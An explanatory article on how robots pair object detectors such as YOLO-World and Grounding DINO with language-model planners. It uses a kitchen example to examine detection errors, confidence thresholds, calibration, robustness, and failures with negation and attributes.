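# Safety of Vision-Language Object Detection in Robots

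## How does a robot combine an object detector with a language model?

An object detector is a model that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a set of rectangles, called boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Many robots pair a fast detector with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The detector locates the objects, and the language model acts as the planner, turning an instruction into steps. Conventional motion software then moves the arm.

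*Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that take verbal instructions, divides such a system into language, perception and control modules. In a typical modular design, a language or vision-language model reads the instruction and predicts an intermediate goal, such as a grasp point, and a classical motion planner computes the joint movements that reach it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead uses one network that takes the camera image and the instruction and outputs robot motion directly. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) points out that when a VLA fails, it may be unclear whether perception, language or motion was at fault. With a modular robot, an engineer can inspect the bounding boxes and the plan.

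Take a kitchen robot with a camera above a table and the instruction to clear the mugs. Two mugs and a bowl stand on the table, and a person's hand rests beside the right-hand mug. For an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a detector that works well might return this (the figures are invented):

| Label | Confidence | Left edge | Top edge | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.91 | 120 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
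| mug | 0.84 | 400 | 210 | 100 | 100 |
| bowl | 0.77 | 240 | 150 | 140 | 90 |
| hand | 0.62 | 505 | 230 | 120 | 80 |

The right-hand mug ends at pixel 500 and the hand begins at pixel 505. Before the arm can move, the robot must also turn pixels into a point in space. It does this by back-projection, which calculates the point from the pixel, its measured depth and the camera's parameters.

### From one image to a handful of boxes

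Early neural detectors ran a classifier over about two thousand candidate regions per image, and the best known, R-CNN, took more than 40 seconds per image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala et al., 2015) replaced this procedure with a single network that processes the whole image once and outputs all the boxes together. The model, YOLO, ran at 45 frames per second, fast enough for live video. Different groups have since released many successors under the same name.

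The original version of YOLO divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains the centre of an object detects that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, which makes 98 per image. Each box consists of five numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width, its height and a confidence value. Each cell also predicts one set of probabilities over the classes, of which the training data had 20. Because a cell can hold only one class, the design had trouble with small objects in groups, and Redmon and colleagues gave flocks of birds as an example.

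They defined the confidence value as

confidence = Pr(object) × IoU,

where IoU stands for intersection over union, the standard measure of how well two boxes agree. It is the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose the detector draws the right-hand mug's box at the correct size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The true and the predicted box then share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The same slip on a more distant mug, only 40 pixels wide and high, gives 800 ÷ 2,400, or 0.33. Small objects therefore lose far more from an error of a given size, and wrongly placed boxes were the original YOLO's main source of error.

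A common benchmark rule counts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 as correct. The shifted box around the right-hand mug passes even though it now covers a 15-pixel-wide strip of the person's hand, so benchmark accuracy does not measure safety around people.

The original YOLO calculates the final score for a label by multiplying the confidence by the probability of the class. The score therefore combines how likely the label is to be right with how tightly the box fits, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that boxes scored 0.62 are right 62 percent of the time. Newer versions work from many more positions. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an output with 8,400 candidates per image, each with four numbers for the box and a score for every class.

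Most of those candidates are worthless, and two filters remove them. One is the confidence threshold. The software discards any detection that scores below it. A demonstration page from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26 and several earlier releases, sets the threshold at 0.25, which keeps all four rows of the table. A threshold of 0.70 keeps the mugs and the bowl but discards the hand.

The other filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, which arise because several neighbouring positions usually respond to the same mug. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same label whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, then repeats with the next remaining box. The Ultralytics demonstration uses a limit of 0.70. At that limit, the filter deletes a duplicate of the right-hand mug's box shifted by 10 pixels (IoU 0.82) but keeps one shifted by 20 pixels (IoU 0.67),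 leaving the robot with three boxes for two mugs. It can also delete a real mug's box if one mug stands partly behind another and their boxes overlap by more than the limit. No single limit avoids both mistakes in every scene.

YOLOv10, from 2024, showed that the network could learn to do this step itself. During training it has two output branches. One learns from many candidate positions per object, which gives it more examples, and the other learns to give exactly one box per object, so it doesn't need non-maximum suppression. YOLO26 keeps both branches and by default uses the one-box branch, which returns at most 300 detections per image. This lowers accuracy slightly. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, Ultralytics reports a mean average precision of 40.9 to 57.5 across the five model sizes with non-maximum suppression and 40.1 to 56.9 without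 it. Mean average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects, labelling them correctly and placing the boxes well. The version without suppression takes 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, and a robot's onboard computer may well be slower.

### Four ways to be wrong

A miss occurs when the detector returns no box for an object that is present. A missed mug stays on the table, but if the detector misses the hand, every later stage may treat the space beside the right-hand mug as empty.

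A false detection is a box for an object that is not there. A picture of a mug on a cloth place mat can produce one, and the arm then reaches for the picture. The leftover duplicate from the previous paragraphs has a similar effect because it reports a third mug that does not exist.

A wrong label is an error in which the box is on a real object but the name is incorrect. If the detector labels the bowl a "mug", the robot puts it in the dishwasher with soup still in it. A robot that is tidying up may try to pick up the hand if it is labeled a "cloth".

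A misplaced box has the right label but the wrong position or size. When the mug's box slid 20 pixels over the hand, the list of objects still looked correct: two mugs, a bowl and a hand.

Raising the confidence threshold removes false detections, such as a mug that isn't there, but if it is raised far enough, the detector will also miss real objects, such as a hand. Raising it does little to reduce the other two errors, mislabelled boxes and somewhat misplaced ones, because the detector can give those boxes high scores.

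### Matching image regions to words

A conventional detector recognises only the classes in its training data. COCO's 80 categories include "cup" and "person" but neither "mug" nor "hand". For a kitchen robot, "cup" is a good enough label for a mug. The missing "hand" class is a bigger problem, because a detector trained on COCO has to recognise a forearm at the edge of the picture as a person.

Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list with text queries, words or phrases that the user or another program supplies. Their usual basis is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or a piece of an image. CLIP, a model trained on a very large number of images with captions, produces embeddings in which a phrase and a picture of the same thing lie close together. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-World*, joined CLIP's text half to a YOLO detector. For every candidate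 box k the network outputs an object embedding e, and for every query j the text encoder supplies an embedding w. After scaling both to length one, the model computes

score(k, j) = α × (e · w) + β,

where α and β are numbers learned in training. The product e · w is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. If the right-hand mug's box gets 0.8 against "mug", 0.5 against "bowl" and 0.1 against "hand", it receives the label "mug". Take "mug" out of the queries and the best remaining match is "bowl"; whether a box with that label appears depends only on the threshold.

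This comparison takes little compute because the words do not change from frame to frame. YOLO-World encodes the queries once, stores the result in the network's weights and then runs without the text encoder. Cheng and colleagues call this approach "prompt-then-detect". The model scored 35.4 on LVIS, a benchmark with 1,203 categories, at 52 frames per second. The drawback of this approach is that it compresses each query, however long, into a single embedding. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) tries to fix this weakness.

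*YOLOE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same comparison between object and text embeddings. It adds a small auxiliary network that adjusts the text embeddings during training and then merges into the detector's last layer, so the finished model needs no more computation to run than an ordinary YOLO. The small version of YOLOE scored 3.5 points higher on LVIS than the second edition of YOLO-World and ran 1.4 times as fast. YOLOE also accepts a visual prompt, such as a box around a sample object, and has a mode that needs no prompt. In that mode, it compares each position with a single learned embedding that stands for "any object", then looks up names for the occupied positions in a large built-in vocabulary. The prompt-free mode is attractive for a robot because it can report things that nobody thought to ask about.

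*Grounding DINO* (2023) connects text and image more closely by mixing them inside the network, so that each influences how the model processes the other. Dabaja and Celik (2026), in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, explain that Grounding DINO encodes a prompt in pieces smaller than a sentence, which stops the names in a long query list from interfering with one another. The model has to repeat the mixing for each new image, and Cheng and colleagues count it among the detectors that are awkward to deploy on small devices because they need so much computation.

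As of late 2026, the current Ultralytics release is YOLO26, released in January. In November, the company's model list offered a waiting list for YOLO27 but no launch date. Ultralytics recommends YOLOE and YOLO-World for open-vocabulary detection. YOLO26 also has its own YOLOE edition, whose largest model scores 40.6 on a subset of LVIS. The list includes Meta's segmentation model, SAM 3, which takes a short noun phrase, outlines every matching object in the image, and separately scores whether the object is present at all. New research models are still appearing, including *RT-DETR-World* (2026) in October.

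Some vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input, now detect objects themselves. *OVEarth-Bench* (2026) describes one, Rex-Omni, with 3 billion parameters. According to IT Business Net's *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (2026), a reprinted press release, Ultralytics released its own on 2 December and says it is up to 12 times as fast as leading general-purpose models. But the company presents it mainly as a tool for labelling images. It expects customers to use those images to train an ordinary YOLO model, a fast, separate detector, for live use on the device.

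### Three ways to connect the parts

In the most direct arrangement, the detector runs first and software turns its boxes into an object list, text or data that gives the planner the objects in the scene and their locations. Tankersley and colleagues built a robot of this type in simulation. An open-vocabulary detector finds the objects, a second model refines their outlines, and a depth camera supplies their approximate positions and heights. The results go into a memory that records each object's label, colour, shape, position and visibility. A language model receives a summary of this memory and may answer only in symbolic terms, specifying which object to move, where to put it, from which side to approach and what to avoid. A checking program rejects any answer that contains coordinates or gripper widths.

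This division protects the robot from measurements that the language model has made up, but not from errors in the detector's list of objects. If the detector misses a person's hand, the planner has no record of anyone at the table, and the instruction to clear the mugs looks safe. A false detection adds a step for a mug that does not exist, and a bowl mislabeled as a mug gets cleared away. If the planner works only with names such as "mug 2", a misplaced box does not change the plan, but the motion software still receives the wrong position.

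The planner can also run before the detector, turning the instruction into an object name that it passes to an open-vocabulary detector as a text query. The robot then doesn't need a complete inventory of the kitchen, and the detector doesn't need new training for an unusual request. But the detector returns detections only for the queried object. In the example scene, the query "mug" returns both mugs correctly but not the hand. A benchmark that tested only mug detection would give this output a perfect score.

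Searching by name also assumes that the object is there. If somebody has already cleared the mugs, a search for "mug" may match the bowl closely enough to pass the threshold, and the robot then acts on the wrong label. Longer query lists that always include "hand" and "person" partly address this. The extra words add little computation in YOLO-World, which encodes its words in advance. SAM 3 runs each phrase as a separate query against the image, so computation grows with the number of phrases, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes. Tankersley and colleagues combine the two orders by guiding their detector with both words from the command and a general inventory of the scene.

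Alternatively, the detector's output can go to software that watches for people and obstacles and can slow, stop or divert the arm regardless of the plan. The simulated robot has a partial version of this. When the language model planner lists an object to avoid, the motion software, which is ordinary code, looks up the area the object occupies, enlarges it by a margin that depends on the gripper and the task, and treats the result as a solid obstacle when it computes a path. This protects the hand beside the mug only if the detector has found the hand and the planner has listed it. A dedicated monitoring layer would not need the planner to list the hand, and it would keep checking during the movement.

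The safety layer would still depend on the detector. A missed object is the dangerous error. A false detection only stops the arm unnecessarily, though staff may switch the layer off if this happens too often. A misplaced box puts the protected zone in the wrong place. The effect of a wrong label depends on the design. If a hand is labelled "cloth", a layer that avoids every solid object will still steer around it, but one that reacts only to "person" or "hand" will not.

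Grasping also needs a higher confidence threshold than watching. A high threshold, such as 0.70, helps keep the robot from grabbing at mugs that aren't there, but in the example scene it also removes the hand, which scored 0.62. If one detector serves both purposes, the watching layer has to receive the low-scoring boxes before the grasping filter removes them.

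## What does the detector get wrong when nobody is interfering?

The network can fail to produce a usable box for an object when the light is dim, the camera is moving, or the object is half hidden or unlike anything in the training images. Lowering the confidence threshold recovers a hand that scored 0.62, but not one that has no usable box.

### Light, blur and noise

Researchers usually study these conditions by damaging ordinary photographs in measured steps and running the detector again. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test of the open-vocabulary models YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT, an earlier design from 2022. The test applied fifteen kinds of damage to COCO photographs, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the mean average precision at the mildest and strongest levels for six of the fifteen.

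| Damage | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 23.3 → 17.9 | 33.5 → 23.4 | 26.1 → 24.9 |
| Fog | 20.9 → 15.4 | 29.8 → 19.6 | 23.9 → 21.9 |
| Motion blur | 19.4 → 5.5 | 27.9 → 2.8 | 21.8 → 10.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.4 → 4.6 | 28.2 → 2.1 | 21.8 → 12.7 |
| Contrast | 21.1 → 2.3 | 29.7 → 1.6 | 23.7 → 11.0 |
| JPEG compression | 27.3 → 13.0 | 24.9 → 2.6 | 24.3 → 14.3 |

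YOLO-World scored 39.3 on undamaged photographs. Its score remained usable under strong changes in brightness and heavy fog, but fell almost to zero under strong blur, noise or loss of contrast. It led on five of these types of damage at the mildest level and came last on four at the strongest. Grounding DINO, which needs far more computation, kept about half its score on those four. A detector's ranking on clear pictures is therefore a poor guide to its ranking on blurred ones.

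The models are now two to four years old, though Ultralytics still recommends YOLO-World. The test was also easier than real use, because each query list named exactly the classes in the picture, which a robot seldom knows in advance. *The Cost of Omission* (2026) reports that detectors lose accuracy when the query leaves out other objects in the scene.

On a second set of images, mostly paintings, sketches, cartoons, tattoos and handmade copies of COCO objects, YOLO-World averaged 23.4 and Grounding DINO 41.5. The higher score is not obviously better for a robot, because a detector that recognises a drawn cup as a cup will also report a mug printed on a place mat.

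Changing the background texture behind the same objects also lowered YOLO-World's score from 49.8 to 28.4, while Grounding DINO's rose slightly. This may be partly why glassware is hard to detect. Within the outline of a drinking glass, a camera mostly records the table behind it, so the glass looks different on different tablecloths.

Blur is a routine problem for moving robots. In the tests for *LOVON* (2025), a navigation system for legged robots, the robot approached a backpack, a chair or a person at 0.3 to 0.7 metres per second while its camera took about 15 images a second. When the robot was running, the YOLO detector failed to recognise a visible target in many frames. A filter that rejects blurred frames increased the rate of usable frames by about 25 percent, but each rejected frame leaves the robot without new information for that moment.

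The training images, and even how the software shrinks the picture, can matter more than the YOLO version. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026) trained five generations, from YOLOv5 to YOLO11, to find 23 kinds of workshop tool seen by a camera above a robot. They started with 439 training photographs and added darker, blurred, noisy and rotated copies. On clean test images, the average score for each generation was between 80 and 82 with the copies and between 57 and 64 without them.

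When strong noise was added as random black and white pixels, the scores fell to between 22 and 29 with the default resizing method, bilinear interpolation, but stayed between 75 and 79 with area interpolation, another standard method. This difference of about 50 points came from a setting outside the network. Bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from a few neighbouring ones, so stray pixels survive. Area interpolation averages over the whole patch that the new pixel replaces, which dilutes them.

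Apart from noise, changes in brightness hurt the performance of these tool detectors the most. Versions trained on COCO performed well when brightness changed but badly under strong blur and noise. All the tools lay on a smooth background in even light, so scores would probably be lower in a cluttered kitchen.

### Blind spots

Detectors also miss objects in clear pictures. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint unusual objects over real ones in street photographs. They described each unusual object to the generator with up to four random dictionary words and discarded the failed pictures by hand, which left 3,539 synthetic images to compare with 179 real ones. An object counted as found if a box scoring at least 0.1 overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5.

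With the query "object", Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real objects (14 percent) and 582 of the painted ones (16 percent). It also produced 1,888 false detections on the real images, more than ten per image, though some may have been real objects that nobody had labelled. YOLO-World's best query was "object on the street". With it, the model made only 197 false detections on the real images but missed 46 of the real objects (26 percent) and 1,747 of the painted ones (49 percent). The threshold was already 0.1, which left little room to recover these objects by lowering it.

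An object's position affected detection more than its type did. For selected scenes, the researchers painted 2,000 objects into the images at random positions on the road, and the missed objects clustered in particular regions of the image. The clusters remained when every painted object was a robot. Their locations varied by scene, model and query, so an engineer cannot map them once and avoid them.

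The result is limited because the painted objects are not photorealistic, and the scenes where detectors missed many of them overlapped only partly with the scenes where they missed real objects (correlations of 0.44 to 0.61). Still, detecting a mug in the middle of the table is weak evidence that a detector will find a hand near the edge.

Blind spots can also make a detector repeat the same error across video frames, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. A hand resting in a blind spot can stay undetected for as long as it rests there. Multiplying the miss rate for single images can therefore understate the risk. If a detector misses a hand in 5 percent of images, this method gives a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing it in three given frames, but only by assuming that the errors are independent.

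### Objects that are not on the list

A closed-set detector has a fixed list of classes and scores each candidate box only against those classes. An unknown object therefore either receives a known label or, if no score passes the threshold, goes undetected. Training usually makes this worse because it treats every unlabelled part of a picture as background, including real objects outside the list. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (Pätzold, Nogga and Behnke, 2025) notes that such detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar examples of a class they do cover. In a kitchen, that might be an oddly shaped mug.

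Open-vocabulary detectors have the same problem whenever the right word is missing from the query list. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objects near the known classes from objects far from them. The detector gives a near object the name of something it resembles, so it may label a mug a "bowl" when "mug" is not among the queries. It ignores a far object, which resembles nothing on the list, such as the hand when the only query is "mug".

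Adding the catch-all query "object" helps only a little. When Li and colleagues gave YOLO-World the known class names plus "object", it found 16.6 percent of the unknown objects in a benchmark of everyday photographs and 2.1 percent of those in driving scenes. It scored well on the known classes in the photograph benchmark (71.9), so testing only on known classes would not reveal the problem.

Their remedy starts from the embedding of the word "object" and moves it away from the classes that the detector already knows:

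w(unknown) = w(object) − α × m / ‖m‖

Here m is the mean embedding of the known classes, ‖m‖ is its length, and α sets the size of the shift. The result matches regions that look like objects in general but not like the known ones, which addresses far objects. For near objects, a second component compares each region with a learned reference for every known class and marks poor matches as unknown.

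Together the two parts raised the share of unknown objects found to 73.5 percent in the everyday photographs and 45.5 percent in the driving scenes. In the everyday photographs, the number of unknown objects mislabelled as known ones fell from 9,070 to 1,038. However, none of the reported measures penalises an "unknown" box on a bare patch of road, so the method's false alarm rate is unclear. That rate would matter a great deal for a robot that stops at every unknown object.

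A robot that stays in one place can learn what its empty table looks like. In *Identifying the Unknown*, Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) tried this on NICOL, a humanoid upper body that sits at a table and uses a language model as its planner. Their main test has 585 images of everyday objects, with reflections, shadows, overlapping and upside-down items, and distortion from a fisheye lens. The objects are small, typically 99 pixels across in an image 1,920 pixels wide. Given the correct class names, the largest YOLO-World model reached an average precision of only 27.8, even at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.5. On 48 rarer objects, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier, YOLOE in its prompt-free mode found and named 14.2 percent correctly. It also produced many false detections with high confidence.

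Allgeuer and colleagues trained their own system on pictures of the bare table. It flags anything that does not belong there and passes each flagged region to a separate classifier for naming. It scored 88.2 for finding objects, regardless of name, under the same lenient rule. Its best version found and named 82.6 percent of the rarer objects. The comparison favours their system because it was trained on this table. The system also needs about half a second per image, which is slow for monitoring a moving hand, but its results show that the objects were visible enough to find.

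Vision-language models can also do well when they are given the number and names of the objects in a scene. In *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a Qwen model with this information located the objects correctly in 92.4 percent of 341 robot episodes. But such models also make false detections. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a huge collection of web images and found about 950,000 on which one of three models reported an absent object. The errors occurred in groups of similar images. For example, one model reported a leopard in photographs of beads.

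Robot-image test sets are still much smaller than COCO. *Pro-Bench* (2026) improves on earlier ones, with more than 13,000 frames from several robotic settings under varied light and viewpoints.

### Why average precision does not measure safety

Most of the scores above are average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for one class. Mean average precision averages this area over all classes and, in the stricter version, also over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95.

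Average scores hide failures that matter for a robot's safety. In a benchmark with 80 equally weighted classes, if the score for "person" falls from 60 to 20, the average drops by only half a point. Each class's score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which covers every confidence threshold, but the robot runs at only one. The benchmark also counts all objects within a class equally and doesn't penalize a missed hand more than a missed spoon.

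Researchers on self-driving cars have proposed several replacements. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, sort objects by the risk of collision and report recall separately for each rank. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) puts the danger into a single number. In simplified form,

safety-weighted recall = total weight of the detected objects ÷ total weight of all objects.

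If the two mugs and the bowl in the kitchen scene each have a weight of 1 and the hand has a weight of 20, a detector that misses only the hand has a safety-weighted recall of 3 ÷ 23, or 0.13. Its ordinary recall is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

Real detectors can show gaps of this kind. In one test in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), YOLOv3, a model from 2018, had a precision of 0.82 but scored only 0.14 on a safety metric that accounts for speed and object type. *EPSM* (2025) argues that this metric's rule for deciding which objects matter works poorly in dangerous situations. Every measure of this type has a similar weakness, because somebody has to choose the weights. The 20 for the hand is a judgement, and a different number would give a different score.

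*Synthetica* (2024), a work on training robot detectors with artificial images, also questions mean average precision, but argues for more emphasis on precision because fewer false detections make the robot safer. The driving researchers worry more about misses and accept some false alarms to avoid them. Both can be right, because a false detection can either start a movement, as when the robot reaches for a mug that isn't there, or stop one, as when it detects a hand that isn't there.

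### One threshold for mugs and hands

Suppose a test set from the kitchen contains 100 mugs and 100 hands, and the detector also produces spurious candidates for both. The counts below are invented. At a threshold of 0.70, the detector keeps 91 mug candidates, of which 88 are real and 3 are spurious, so it misses 12 of the 100 mugs. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Threshold | Real mugs kept | Mugs missed | False mugs | Real hands kept | Hands missed | False hands |
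|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 88 | 12 | 3 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 95 | 5 | 15 | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 2 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 50 |

For picking up mugs, a threshold of 0.70 is better than 0.25. At 0.70, 3 of 91 reaches (3 percent) go to a mug that is not there, compared with 40 of 138 (29 percent) at 0.25. The detector misses ten more mugs at 0.70, but those mugs stay on the table.

A threshold of 0.70 is too high for avoiding hands because it leaves 40 hands unprotected. Lowering it to 0.25 reduces that number to 5 but causes 48 extra stops.

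No single threshold works if the owner will accept at most 5 missed hands and wants at most 5 percent of reaches to be for mugs that aren't there. The detector misses at least 20 hands at any threshold of 0.45 or higher. At 0.45 or lower, it reports at least 15 false mugs alongside at most 100 real ones, so at least 13 percent of reaches fail.

Separate thresholds for the two classes do meet them and take no extra work to set up, but the detector still misses 5 hands in 100. Lowering the hand threshold further might catch some of those, but it would add to the 50 false alarms.

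### Is a score of 0.9 right nine times in ten?

Choosing thresholds from counts requires labelled images from the robot's own kitchen. It would be easier if the scores were calibrated, so that 90% of boxes scored 0.9 were right, 60% of those scored 0.6, and likewise for other scores. *Cal-DETR* (2023) describes the usual measure of calibration error. Boxes are grouped into bins by score, and the error is the average absolute difference between each bin's average score and its precision, weighted by the number of boxes in the bin. If one bin has 100 boxes with an average score of 0.9, of which 80 are right, and another has 300 boxes with an average score of 0.4, of which 180 are right, the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, and the calibration error is (100 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.2) ÷ 400 = 0.175.

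Open-vocabulary detectors give large objects much higher confidence scores than small ones. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) tested eight COCO categories with 80 images each. They classed objects covering less than 32 × 32 pixels as small and those covering at least 96 × 96 as large. The average scores for small and large objects were 0.180 and 0.520 with Grounding DINO, 0.085 and 0.279 with OWL-ViT, and 0.145 and 0.615 with YOLO-World.

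Their explanation is that the detector averages image features over the region of the object before comparing them with the query. With fewer pixels, the average is noisier and its embedding points further away from the right direction. They derive the approximation

expected score ≈ cos θ × (1 − κ / 2a),

where θ is the angle between the query and a noise-free embedding of the object, a is the area in pixels and κ is the amount of noise. As the area grows, the score rises towards cos θ. Other things that go with size, such as a cluttered background, may also contribute.

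In the kitchen image, the hand's box covers 120 × 80 = 9,600 pixels, just enough to count as large. At twice the distance it would be medium-sized, and at four times the distance it would be small. The detector would then tend to give the same hand a lower score. Soon and Hsieh needed a threshold of 0.476 to find half of the large objects and 0.129 to find half of the small ones. The wording of the query also shifts the scores.

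Boxes were generally right more often than their scores implied, by an average of 0.384 for small objects and 0.205 for large ones. But the calibration errors, which give more weight to bins with more boxes, were nearly equal, at 0.102 for small objects and 0.110 for large ones. How much worse the scores are for small objects therefore depends on the measure.

Soon and Hsieh propose a correction that uses a fixed formula to raise the scores of small objects, so a score of 0.129 becomes about 0.20. It increased the share of small objects found among the ten highest-scoring boxes from 34.7 to 41.5 percent. But it also ranked false detections higher, and overall average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.476. Even an ideal threshold for small objects hardly improved the balance between precision and recall, because real and false boxes had similar scores. A system that watches for hands could still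 use a low threshold, since it can tolerate more false alarms than that balance allows.

Better calibration would not reveal missed objects. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) points out that an object the detector fails to report has no score to calibrate. Any statistical guarantee based on scores requires counting such objects separately, using labelled images. For example, a detector that is shown 100 hands and returns ten boxes, each with a score of 0.9 and nine of them correct, is perfectly calibrated but has missed 91 hands.

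## Does the detector understand the words it is given?

Suppose the robot is now told to clear the mug that is not hot. Its planner can parse the instruction, but a robot that searches by name finds the mug by sending a text query to an open-vocabulary detector. If the query is "the mug that is not hot", the detector may well return both mugs, and the robot may then pick up the hot one.

Comparing embeddings does not involve parsing the query's grammar. The newest YOLO-style detectors still rely on this comparison, as Sapkota and Karkee describe in *YOLOE-26* (2026). YOLO-World gets its text embeddings from CLIP, which gives "the mug that is not hot" an embedding that points mostly in the direction of "mug". Grounding DINO uses BERT, an older language model trained only on text, as Feng, Liu and colleagues note in *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025).

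CLIP's training helps to explain this. The model learned to match photographs with their captions, and the nouns are usually enough for that. If a caption mentions a mug, for example, few of the other pictures in the batch will contain one. Ignoring a "not" rarely led to a wrong match, because captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. *What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that negation words make up about 0.08 percent of LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned web images, and 0.04 percent of the smaller Flickr30k.

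### Negation

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, gave CLIP a photograph and four descriptions, only one of which was true. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the true description named objects in the picture, but only 3 percent of the time when the true description said something was absent. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

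The score is so far below chance because a model that ignores the word "not" prefers any sentence that mentions something visible. For a photograph of a dog, it chooses "This image does not include a dog" over the true statement that there is no cat. Larger models did no better, even with seven times as many parameters.

Kang and colleagues found the same weakness in complete detectors, which returned identical boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". On a benchmark of negated descriptions, Grounding DINO had a false-positive rate of 63.2 percent. Its average precision of 54.0 overstates its performance, because a detector that returns the same box for "black dog" and "dog that is not black" still gets credit for the correct description. Grounding DINO scored 36.8 on a stricter version of the metric, which removes overlapping boxes for contradictory descriptions.

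Kang and colleagues examined the detector's attention weights, which set how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. Negation words received notably low weights, and their influence faded before the layers that make the final decision. The encoder also processes "not" and "hot" as separate pieces. In a simplified model that averages the pieces, "not" contributes one sixth of the embedding of "the mug that is not hot".

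Their remedy merges "not hot" into one unit and gives "not" twice the weight of "hot". If the whole query becomes three units, the share of "not" rises from 1/6 to 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. They also trained the detector on 91,110 new captions about present and absent features. The stricter score rose to 47.6 and the false-positive rate fell, but the detector still accepts 44.1 percent of the descriptions it should reject. A robot is better off if its planner leaves "not" out of the query, asks for "mug", and lets another component choose between the mugs.

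### Colours, materials and relations

Attributes such as colour cause similar problems. In an example from Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DSAA*, Grounding DINO matches a black dog to the prompt "green dog" but not to "green object", so it can evidently distinguish green from black. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a strong noun outweighs the colour, and they measured this effect in the text embeddings. Descriptions that differed only in an attribute were 0.230 apart on average with a neutral noun such as "object", but 0.135 apart with a specific noun such as "dog" (a distance of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction).

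Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDED*, describe nearly the opposite problem. When they asked a detector for "a dog with a head", it drew a box around only the head. In their view, the attribute had overwhelmed the noun. The two accounts are compatible because in both cases a single text representation has to specify both the kind of object to find and which one of that kind. Whether the noun or the attribute dominates may depend on the phrase and the encoder.

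Both groups used FG-OVD, a benchmark that gives the detector one correct description of each object and up to ten wrong ones. In its "trivial" set, the wrong descriptions describe other things, while in its "hard" set they differ from the correct one by a single attribute. The table shows mean average precision before and after each group's changes. LaMI-DETR is another open-vocabulary detector.

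| Detector | Trivial | Hard | Average of all eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 62.5 | 17.0 | 33.5 |
| Grounding DINO, attribute words strengthened | 63.3 | 38.5 | 54.0 |
| Grounding DINO, noun first and attributes afterwards | 57.1 | 35.1 | 45.9 |
| LaMI-DETR | 63.5 | 29.2 | 43.2 |
| LaMI-DETR, noun first and attributes afterwards | 72.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

Jiang and colleagues strengthen the attribute words inside the text encoder. The approach of Li and colleagues suits a robot with separate parts, because it splits the job. For "the red mug", a language model first separates "mug" from "red". The detector then searches mainly for "mug", and a retrained version of CLIP compares each box with the full phrase. The final score is

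final score = (detector's score)^0.6 × (attribute score)^0.4.

Suppose the detector scores a red mug and a blue mug at 0.9 each, and their attribute scores for "red mug" are 0.8 and 0.2. The final scores are then 0.86 and 0.49, so a threshold of 0.70 keeps only the red mug. Each box's attribute scores add up to 1 across all the phrases on the list, so the list has to include an alternative such as "blue mug". If "red mug" were the only phrase, every box would get an attribute score of 1.

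Both groups trained on FG-OVD's own training data, which may account for some of the gains. Ordinary extra training on that data raised LaMI-DETR's average to only 50.9, so the split contributes something. But on a different benchmark, with 598 kinds of vehicle described in whole sentences, the modified LaMI-DETR scored less than 0.01 out of 100.

Relations usually make a query longer, and detectors do worse on longer queries. On a benchmark that Kang and colleagues used, OWL-ViT scored 20.7 for descriptions of one to three words and 5.3 for those of ten or more. Grounding DINO's score fell from 22.6 to 16.5. "The mug to the left of the bowl" also contains the same words as "the bowl to the left of the mug", so an encoder that mostly registers nouns will barely distinguish them. A modular robot can avoid the problem by asking the detector for "mug" and "bowl" separately and comparing the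 positions of the boxes in ordinary code.

### Missing parts

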